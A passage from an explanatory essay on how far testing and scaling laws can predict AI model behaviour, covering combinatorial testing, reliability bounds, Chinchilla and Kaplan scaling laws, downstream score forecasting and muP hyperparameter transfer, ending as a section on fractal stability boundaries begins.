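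The saving is larger when each parameter has more values. An encyclopedia chapter, *Combinatorial Testing*, gives the example of 20 parameters with five values each. This gives 95 trillion designs, as in the last row of the grid table, but as few as 45 tests can include every pair.

Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, studied how many parameters it takes to cause a real failure. They used 15 years of medical device recalls, as well as failures in a web browser, a server and a NASA database. One or two parameters caused most of the failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all the failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six parameters. Nearly all the systems had failed on their own, though NIST notes that the errors in one study were deliberately planted.

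Testing all pairs therefore finds many bugs but can still miss a large share. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a study of software that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Tests of all pairs found over 80 per cent of two kinds of bug in the planning component, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. Covering all groups of six parameters is more thorough and still feasible in principle. With five values per parameter, it takes at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests, since each test includes only one combination of values for a given group of six.

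The limit of six comes from failures that people noticed and diagnosed. A failure that occurs only when ten settings are combined would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it could easily be missing from the reports. The findings also come from conventional software, where a program takes one branch or another depending on a few conditions. They don't establish whether the behaviour of neural networks depends on so few settings at a time.

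Even where the limit holds, a covering array is a much weaker thing than an empirical map. The smallest interesting example has three options and four tests:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Every pair of settings appears once. If the system fails whenever A and B are both on, test 4 reveals it. But test 4 is also the only test with A on and C off, and the only one with B on and C off, so the engineer can't tell which pair causes the failure. If the failure occurs only when all three options are on, every test passes.

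With a graded outcome such as loss, the four results must determine eight unknown values. They are sufficient if each option adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, because the only unknowns are then the starting value and three effects. That condition fails when there is an interaction, and both Durand's blades and Lingle's learning rates had one. An array can also miss a failure that lies between the chosen values of a continuous parameter. An array that used only the learning rates 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁸ would have missed the failure at width 2048.

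### Failures that testers may never see

The counts so far assume that one test reveals a design's outcome. If the outcome is a rate of failure, each design needs many trials. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs that it will meet in use, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same source. The probability of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 independent trials will reveal a failure at least 95 per cent of the time. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing at this confidence that the rate is below p takes roughly 3/p trials without a failure, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials.

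*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this to aircraft. If software is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, it must run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

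Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after programmers removed the first bug to 0.0008 after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

These times depend heavily on how often a system acts. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second has 360,000 chances to fail on one flight. For a system that receives one input a month, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. Faster computers have also helped. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of testing. The remaining doubts are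 whether the simulated conditions are right and whether the method for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones is reliable. The second doubt is serious for a language model, since someone or something has to judge three million answers.

That earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describes the limit in terms of belief. An observer who starts with no information and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. An observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of failure-free testing that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed this at the start. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in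 5,000 years of running. Each of these faults is negligible on its own, but there may be many of them, and testing will hardly ever find them.

Littlewood and Strigini insist that a reliability figure applies to one program in one environment. Programmers who fix a fault may introduce a worse one, and the only direct way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time. On this view, a bound from 3,000 trials no longer applies once someone modifies the system.

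Engineers would need an assumption, such as the smoothness used in the grid calculation, to apply the bound to a modified design. Littlewood and Strigini reject smoothness for software, where failures come from particular combinations of events and "continuity assumptions cannot be used". Even if smoothness held with L = 1, predicting a failure rate to within 1 in 1,000 would require testing 500 values of each parameter. For two parameters, that means 250,000 designs, or 750 million trials at 3,000 trials per design.

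## How well do scaling laws predict models that nobody has trained?

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the largest models can typically be trained only once, so developers can't compare several versions. Developers instead train many small models, fit a scaling law to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a model that may cost thousands of times as much to train. The large model is so far from every tested design that assuming only that loss changes smoothly would allow almost any loss, so the prediction depends on the fitted formula continuing to hold.

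### A formula with five constants

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann's team at DeepMind:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

As before, L is the loss and N is the number of weights. D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other five symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited training text, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

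Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula by guessing its five constants, then adjusting them to reduce the total error between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The error measure rises with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs can't dominate the result. The search can get stuck on a poor answer near its starting point, so they repeated it from a grid of guesses and kept the best fit.

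Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of these runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team had tested their own conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values the formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

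Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took about as much computation to train, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996. Gopher's larger size reduces the second term, but its fewer training tokens increase the third term by more, so the formula predicts a lower loss for the smaller model.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, and the value of N that minimises the loss is proportional to C raised to the power β/(α + β). With the refitted constants this exponent is 0.51, so the model and the training text should grow at about the same rate as the budget increases. For Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives about 73 billion weights and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what Hoffmann's team chose.

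### Two maps that gave contradictory advice

Two years before Chinchilla, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated this exponent at 0.73. They advised a developer with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's estimate of about 0.5 implies that both should be about 3.2 times as large.

Kaplan's law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Most of these models trained on about 300 billion tokens, however large they were:

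| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Hoffmann estimated that a model of Gopher's size needed about 5.9 trillion training tokens, some 20 times as many as Gopher was trained on. Chinchilla's results confirmed that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. Chinchilla took less compute to run and scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. It did worse than Gopher in only four subjects.

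Porian and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to find out why the two laws disagreed. They reproduced Kaplan's method on two collections of web text, then corrected one feature after another:

| Method | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
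| Batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

A network's last layer turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team did not count this layer's computation, which understated the total by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. They also gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, often as much text as the small models should have used for their whole training. The small models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, which made it look as though larger computing budgets required little additional text.

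Hoffmann's team had instead suspected the schedule on which Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during training. But Porian's team reached Hoffmann's exponent without lowering the rate at all.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the refitted formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan had studied. They counted weights as Kaplan had, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and got an exponent of 0.78 instead of the formula's true 0.51. They also trained five very small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all weights counted and 0.74 with Kaplan's count.

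Both explanations include the counting error, but it accounts for most of the gap in Pearce and Song's analysis and less than half in Porian's. This may be partly because Porian's team tried to explain Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song started from 0.73, which Kaplan's team reached after adjusting for batch size.

When Porian's team reproduced Kaplan's method, a power law explained at least 99.8 per cent of the variation in the best model size, but its exponent was far too high. More runs of the same kind would have made the wrong exponent look more certain. The error came from holding the warm-up fixed and from how the researchers measured model size. The early cowling tests had similarly left out the position of the nacelle. Porian's team found the warm-up problem by changing the warm-up, so correcting the map took further testing and some idea of where to look,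 but not a full theory of training.

### How researchers fit the formula now

One of Hoffmann's three estimates was also faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting process had stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of summing them. The team also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the third term of the formula by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although the team's other two estimates gave about 20. The faulty estimate's stated uncertainty was so small that achieving it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

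Today's most popular way of finding the best model size is to fit parabolas instead of the whole formula. Researchers choose several computing budgets, train models of different sizes on each, fit a parabola to the losses for each budget, and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method is biased even with perfect data, because a parabola is symmetrical and the real curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal.

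The researchers applied the method to data from Meta's Llama 3 models. It recommended about 60 per cent more training text than a direct fit of the formula. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5 per cent of the computing budget, or about $1.4 million. The two methods nearly agreed once the researchers removed curves that were almost flat or had too few models on one side of the minimum.

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting all five constants together. If α and β are known, finding the other three is a simple linear problem, so the computer has to search over only two numbers. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the advice to fit the formula directly. The rule that model and data should grow roughly equally has held up, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates the two exponents at 0.52 and 0.48. But developers now often train small and medium-sized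 models on much more text than this rule suggests. The rule minimises loss for a given training cost, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use.

A formula can describe a set of runs well and still predict new ones badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to all his fixed-budget runs and got a good match. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, and predicted runs with up to 50 times the largest compute budget in the fit, the predictions got worse. Their own formula treats training as a noisy descent into a bowl with infinitely many directions, where a model with N weights can move along only N of them. In their experiments, it predicted losses better than Hoffmann's at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, and it can also predict the effect of batch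 size. They derived it from simplified theories of training, so this is some evidence that theory can extend the range of a map.

Hoffmann's formula also leaves out most of the design space. It has no term for the quality of the training text or for repeating it, and Hoffmann's runs never completed a full pass through the text. Other researchers have added terms for repeated data, data quality and the numerical precision of the weights. Each extra term has its own constants, which take more runs to estimate.

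### Forecasts made before training finished

The best evidence for scaling laws comes from forecasts that developers made before they knew the result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one made shortly after GPT-4's training began. The developers fitted a law of the form L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss and C is the training compute, to smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. They then used the law to predict GPT-4's final loss, without any partial results from its training. The report calls the prediction highly accurate.

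More recently, the developers of Delphi, a set of research models, registered in advance a forecast of their largest model's final loss. The model had 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens, and its loss came within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, which used 300 times less computation than the training run, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. Registering forecasts matters because developers could otherwise publish only the ones that came true.

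Marin, the team behind Delphi, also preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights, of which only 16 billion are active at a time. A summary of a post by the computer scientist Percy Liang, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), reports that the actual loss was lower, which is good for the developer but still a forecasting error.

In the worked example, training cannot reduce E, which makes up 92 per cent of Chinchilla's predicted loss. An error of 0.2 per cent of the total is therefore 2.5 per cent of the part that training can change. Small differences in predicted loss can also accompany large differences in benchmark scores. The formula's predictions for Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only 1.3 per cent, but the models scored 7.6 percentage points apart on MMLU.

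These forecasts are still remarkable for how far they extrapolate. But OpenAI trained its small models by the same method as GPT-4, and had worked to develop training methods that behaved predictably as models grew. Such a forecast extrapolates along one line through the design space, where settings other than scale stay fixed or follow a set rule, such as one for the learning rate. It provides no evidence about large models off that line. Finding even this line took hundreds of configurations at each model size in the random searches described earlier.

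### From loss to capability

Developers care about loss mainly because models with lower losses tend to be more capable. To forecast a model's score on a task, they often work in two steps: they predict its loss from its size and data, then its score from its loss. The second step assumes a regular relationship between the two, such as

score = a × exp(cL) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task.

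Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, followed such a formula closely. The other 28 showed several kinds of irregularity:

- On some tasks, scores fell as the loss improved.
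- Some scores changed direction, for instance by rising and then falling.
- Some improved overall, but with so much scatter that a prediction would mean little.
- Some showed no trend.
- Some stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply.

A steep rise in scores is particularly hard to forecast. Small models all do about as well as guessing, so their results contain hardly any information about where the rise will begin.

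Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the relationship between loss and task scores depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, keeping the models and their scores the same while changing that text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with the C4 loss, but the order reversed with the code loss. Models trained on more code probably predict code better without being any better at conversation, which would shift their curve.

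Changes in the set-up can also alter the law. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean law in Magnusson's, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Gadre's models covered a wider range of losses and did show a trend, so a missing trend sometimes means only that researchers tested too narrow a range.

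The 39 per cent comes from one group of models and tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better methods may make more tasks predictable. Average performance over many tasks can also improve smoothly when performance on the individual tasks does not. That average is useful to a developer who wants a generally capable model, but not to one who has to know whether a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. The same problem occurs outside ordinary text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss fell steadily as models of chemical structures grew, but that in some settings the loss failed to predict how well the models did on later tasks.

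Defenders of downstream scaling laws can point to a more regular pattern, which is that two models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have similar scores, even if one is larger and the other saw more text. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite three earlier studies that found this, and the random searches in the previous section gave the same result. For a fixed collection of text, then, a developer can treat capability as depending mainly on loss.

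This finding is compatible with the 39 per cent figure. Even if scores on a task jump suddenly, two models with equal losses can have equal scores, as long as the jump comes at the same loss for both. Developers can use the finding to compare models at a loss that someone has already reached, but not to forecast scores at lower losses.

The condition that the data stay the same also excludes many changes a designer might want to make, such as filtering out certain documents, adding more code or writing artificial training text. It also excludes *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, for example to make it refuse harmful requests.

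### Loss and safety

Few of the studies behind these laws measured anything close to a safety outcome. Hoffmann and colleagues compared how often Chinchilla and Gopher produced toxic language. They generated 25,000 unprompted passages from Chinchilla and scored each one with an automatic classifier. The average toxicity was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a difference they considered negligible. Toxicity seemed largely independent of loss, so a law that predicts loss would be little help in predicting toxicity.

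Other outcomes did improve. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood, Chinchilla answered 43.6 per cent correctly without being shown examples, compared with 29.5 per cent for Gopher. It was also better at working out whom a pronoun referred to, but the gain was 3.2 percentage points for male pronouns and 8.3 for female ones, a difference that a formula for the average would not have shown.

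These results compare two models after training, which is much weaker evidence than a forecast. The toxicity test also covered only passages generated without a prompt. Such passages reveal little about how a model replies when asked for harmful text, and people who want harmful text will ask for it. Even if all 25,000 passages had been harmless, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 8,300 such passages are harmful.

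A perfect forecast of loss would not solve this problem, because average loss does not measure safety. Suppose one token in a million of the test text is the first word of a set of dangerous instructions, and a change to the model raises that word's probability from 1 in 22,000 to nearly 1. The loss on that token falls by about 10, so the average loss falls by 0.00001. A forecast error of 0.2 per cent on a loss of 2 is 0.004, which is 400 times as large. Two models could therefore match the same forecast even though one is far more likely to produce the instructions. The change would also look like an improvement, because it lowers the average loss.

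A loss forecast can still help catch mistakes. If a training run ends well above the predicted loss, something has probably gone wrong, such as a programming error or damaged data, and the developers can investigate before anyone uses the model. A run that ends at the predicted loss could have produced either of the two models in the example.

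## Do hyperparameter-transfer rules work without theory?

A scaling law describes models with well-tuned hyperparameters, but good settings at one size can be bad at another. In Lingle's table, the best learning rate at width 128 was far too high at width 2048. Developers can usually train a very large model only once, so they use *hyperparameter transfer*, which means tuning a small model, the *proxy*, and carrying its settings to the large one by a fixed rule.

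An engineer could guess such a rule from Lingle's results without any theory. The best learning rate multiplied by the width is 2 at all three widths, which suggests a rate of 2/width, or 2⁻¹¹ at width 4096. But neighbouring rates in his grid differ by a factor of four, so the exact agreement is partly luck. The guess also gives every layer the same rate, whereas the best-known transfer rule, the *maximal update parametrization* or muP, treats layers differently, and its inventors derived it from theory.

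### Keeping signals the same size at every width

The derivation starts from two conditions that *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) states for every hidden layer. The typical size of the layer's outputs, or *activations*, should not depend on the network's width, and neither should the typical change in them after one training step. A change that grew with width would become extremely large in a very wide network, while one that shrank with width would vanish and the layer would stop learning.

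A hidden layer of width n computes each activation as a weighted sum of n inputs:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose h is the sum of n weighted inputs, each about 1 in size before weighting. Before training, the weights are random with an average of zero, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and h is about √n times the typical weight. To keep h near 1, the typical weight must be about 1/√n, which means a variance of 1/n, as in the conventional scheme.

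The weight changes made in training add up rather than cancel. To increase the activation h, a training step raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones, so all n terms push h the same way. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so h changes by about nη. To keep that change constant as n grows, η must be proportional to 1/n.

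The *embedding layer* looks up a list of n numbers for each token without summing across the width, so its learning rate and initial variance stay the same as the network widens. The output layer sums n terms to score each possible next token. Training pushes the activations in directions set by the output weights, so these terms also tend to have the same sign, and the initial output weights must be about 1/n in size, which means a variance of about 1/n².

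muP makes a similar change to *attention*, the step in which a language model computes how relevant one token is to another. This step multiplies two lists of d numbers item by item and adds the results. The conventional scheme divides the sum by √d, which suits unrelated lists. muP divides by d instead, because training makes the lists related.

### From width 256 to width 4,096

*Tensor Programs V* describes a test of these rules on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256, so the ratio was 16. If the best learning rate for the proxy were 0.0016, the rules for Adam would give these settings:

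| Layer | Rate at width 256 | Rate at width 4,096 | Initial variance at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | unchanged |
| Hidden | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | divided by 16 |
| Output | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | divided by 256 |

One step could then change a hidden activation by about 256 × 0.0016 = 0.41 in the proxy and 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41 in the large model. If the developers copied the proxy's rate to the large model, one step could change an activation there by about 6.6.

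The real proxy had about 40 million weights, 168 times fewer than the large model, and tuning it took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers found afterwards that the two models also encoded word positions differently. They had also trained the model with transferred settings at higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging.

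An experiment on German-to-English translation was better controlled. With the same computing budget, the researchers could try 64 configurations on a quarter-width proxy or five on the full model. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied the proxy's settings without muP, training diverged.

### Fitting the best rate directly

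Developers can also measure the best rate at several sizes and fit a formula to it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this for *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. They trained four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, on about 120 billion tokens, and searched over seven learning rates. For each size they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the rate, and they used a scaling law to estimate the losses after longer training. The result was

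best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model's size lowers the best rate by 14 per cent, and doubling the text lowers it by 22 per cent.

Researchers have also tried to fit rules for batch size. *Tensor Programs V* cites one in which the best learning rate is a/(1 + b/B), where B is the batch size and a and b are constants that depend on the model and task. Under this rule, the best learning rate rises with batch size and levels off when batches are large. But the paper also cites a study that found no consistent relationship between batch size and the best learning rate across datasets and models.

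Zhou and colleagues then compared their formula with muP on models of 4 billion and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. They tuned the muP settings on a proxy with 2 billion weights and added published rules for depth, weight decay and the length of training. The rate from their formula gave better results on both models. After a final phase of training on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5 per cent on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2 per cent with muP. On CMMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, the scores were 42.8 and 40.6 per cent.

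To find out why, Zhou and colleagues measured signals inside the conventionally scaled networks. The signals did not blow up with width, although the theory behind muP had led the researchers to expect that they would. These networks used QK-Norm, which rescales the two lists of numbers that attention multiplies. When the researchers left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the attention signals grew with width. They also tuned the learning rate separately for four parts of the network, including the embedding layer, and gained almost nothing. They concluded that newer architectures already remove much of the imbalance that muP corrects.

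This is evidence that fitting can beat theory, but only over a modest increase in model size. The larger target had four times as many weights as the largest model in the fit, while the GPT-3 transfer covered a factor of 168. Zhou and colleagues did not test how far either method extrapolates, and they used one kind of architecture and one learning-rate schedule. Their version of muP also combined rules from several papers, so we can't tell which rule made it do worse.

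### How much of muP is theory?

An engineer can use muP without theory by copying its rules from a table, but the rules came from an analysis of infinitely wide networks and were then checked with tests. The learning rate multiplied by the width is a coordinate like Durand's V/ND. Reasoning identified it, and tests on a small model find its best value.

The reasoning doesn't fully explain the success, however. Even if the best rescaled rate settles down as width grows, it might do so too slowly for a small proxy to be useful. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast it must settle. Suppose the best loss at width n is above its infinite-width limit by an amount proportional to n^(−α), and the best rate differs from its own limit by an amount proportional to n^(−β). Because the loss near its minimum rises with the square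 of the error, using the rate from a proxy of width n costs a very wide network about n^(−2β). Transfer beats direct tuning, for the same computing budget, only if this penalty shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires

β > α/2

Under its assumptions, the general theory guarantees only that β is at least α/2. Real language models seem to do better than this, but Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial task on which transfer failed. When they trained two-layer networks on it under muP, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192, so an engineer who had tested only narrower networks would have carried over the wrong rate.

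One proposed explanation is that most of the progress in training happens along a few directions that are nearly the same at every width, and that these directions determine the best learning rate. The remaining directions account for the gains from extra width but barely change the best learning rate. This pattern appeared in language models trained with Adam, but with Muon, another training algorithm, progress was spread over many more directions. The explanation is therefore still a conjecture and may not cover every algorithm.

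There is also no general proof. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only linear networks, which lack the non-linear functions between layers that practical networks use. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (October 2026) calls that proof the first formal one of transfer across width. Ghosh and colleagues point out that showing the best learning rate settles as width grows is not enough to show that transfer saves computation.

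*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) explains that some of the theory's assumptions are also false in practice. The derivation assumes that the number of training steps is small compared with the width, that the amount of data stays fixed, and that weight changes align fully with the activations. In real training, the steps far outnumber the width, data usually grows with the model, and the alignment is only partial.

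To find out which parts of muP matter, Kalra and Barkeshli compared it with a conventional scheme in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the network's width. The two schemes differ in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of muP's benefit came from the embedding layer's learning rate. A rate proportional to 1/n suits layers that sum over the width, but in a network 16 times as wide it also slows the embedding layer by a factor of 16. Removing this slowdown made the conventional scheme transfer about as well as muP, while adding it to muP made training unstable.

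The original reasoning was therefore right about the embedding layer, but it took a full set of tests to show that the other three changes did little. The embedding result may also depend on the architecture, since Zhou and colleagues gained almost nothing by tuning the embedding layer's learning rate separately. Without muP, researchers could have run the same tests, but they would not have known which four features to vary.

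### Where transfer fails or is disputed

Transfer across depth is less reliable than transfer across width. Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. The sum of L blocks' contributions is about √L times the size of one if they are unrelated and about L times if they are aligned, so researchers multiply each contribution by either 1/√L or 1/L. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) reviews the dispute over which to use. One group argued for 1/√L, but its argument does not hold when a block contains more than one layer, as real blocks do. Another group found transfer only with 1/L, and a third found it with both, so 1/L is the safer choice for now.

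In *Tensor Programs V*, transfer across depth worked only when the normalization layers came before the main processing steps. This placement also affected how easily Lourie's models could be tuned. *u-μP* (2024), which presents a modified version of muP, reports that the best learning rate stayed constant across width but drifted slightly with batch size and training length and more with depth. It recommends proxy models that differ from the target mainly in width.

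Weight decay causes trouble in long training runs. The muP rules for initial weights assume that the weights stay near their starting sizes. But Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, explain that the weights soon settle at a size proportional to √(η/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay, whatever their starting size. They measured the largest factor by which a hidden layer could stretch its input, and found that it grew roughly as

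√(η/λ) × n^0.75

If η is proportional to 1/n, keeping this factor constant requires λ to be proportional to √n. Earlier work recommended making λ proportional to n, and a 2026 review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, still gives that rule. When width increases from 256 to 4,096, the √n rule multiplies the weight decay by 4, while the linear rule multiplies it by 16. Fan and colleagues' rule is partly theory and partly a fit, because the exponent 0.75 came from measurements.

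New architectures can break the rules. The Normalized Transformer repeatedly rescales its weights and activations to a fixed length, and some of its settings already scale with model size. But Shigida and colleagues found that its best learning rate still drifted with both width and the length of training. They measured the alignment between weights and activations and found it was only partial. They therefore assumed that a sum over the n units of a hidden layer grows as n^¾, between the √n of unrelated terms and the n of fully aligned ones, and set the hidden layers' learning rate proportional to n^(−¾). For a network 16 times as wide, this divides the rate by 8, instead of the 16 that full alignment would imply.

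They also found experimentally that the best learning rate is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −⅓, close to the −0.35 that Zhou and colleagues fitted on a different architecture. With both corrections and a rule for depth, the best rate transferred across width, depth and training length. The theory provided the form of the width rule, and measurement corrected its exponent.

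Researchers have not settled on one method for mixture-of-experts models either. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) checks muP on small runs with a constant weight decay, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) argues for changing the weight decay, and *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a replacement for muP. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes another method, which fixes the length of the weight vectors so that the learning rate needs no adjustment for width. It still relies on a correction for training length that the researchers chose after briefly comparing two values.

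Hyperparameter transfer has also worked on new designs. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for a model with half a million weights was also best for larger models in all three architectures tested, with two random seeds each. In particle physics, however, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports that muP worked as networks grew until a "clear instability" appeared at large sizes. A rule that passes a check on small models may therefore still fail at the intended size.

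### One outcome within one family of models

Even a rule that transfers perfectly applies only to a narrow set of changes. Lavie and colleagues note that the proxy model must train on the same dataset as the large model and must not be too narrow, though a width of about 500 is often enough. *Tensor Programs V* notes that muP may not be sufficient for fine-tuning on small datasets. A designer who changes the data, the training algorithm or how the network normalizes its signals may need to test the rule again.

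Like scaling laws, the rules concern only loss, and a lower loss may not improve other outcomes. The GPT-3 model trained with transferred hyperparameters had a lower loss than the retrained original, but its results were mixed on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It scored higher when given no worked examples (73.5 per cent against 70.8) and lower when given several (74.7 per cent against 77.1). None of these experiments tested whether a learning rate that transfers well for loss also preserves a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

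The success of muP supports the claim that tested maps are enough, but muP involves few design parameters and one easily measured outcome, and theory helped to choose its coordinates.

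## What if a small change to a system has a large effect?

The grid calculation assumed that the outcome changes slowly from one design to the next. If the outcome can jump, testing one design may be little help in predicting the outcome of an almost identical one. AI systems can be sensitive to small changes in their training settings, weights, training data and inputs.

A jump doesn't always ruin a map. Suppose a smooth line on a chart of two hyperparameters separates settings that work from settings that fail. An engineer who tests a grid of settings is unsure only about the grid squares that the line crosses, and halving the spacing halves their total area. A *fractal* boundary has new detail at every magnification, as a coastline does, so a finer grid helps less. If the boundary has dimension D, the number of squares of side s needed to cover it is proportional to s^(−D). Each square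 has an area of s², so the uncertain area is proportional to

s^(2−D)

A smooth line has a dimension of 1, and a boundary so crinkled that it nearly fills the plane has a dimension close to 2. A grid ten times as fine takes 100 times as many tests, and leaves this much of the uncertain area:

| Dimension of the boundary | Uncertain area remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.17 | 15% |
| 1.55 | 35% |
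| 1.98 | 95% |

### The edge of stable training

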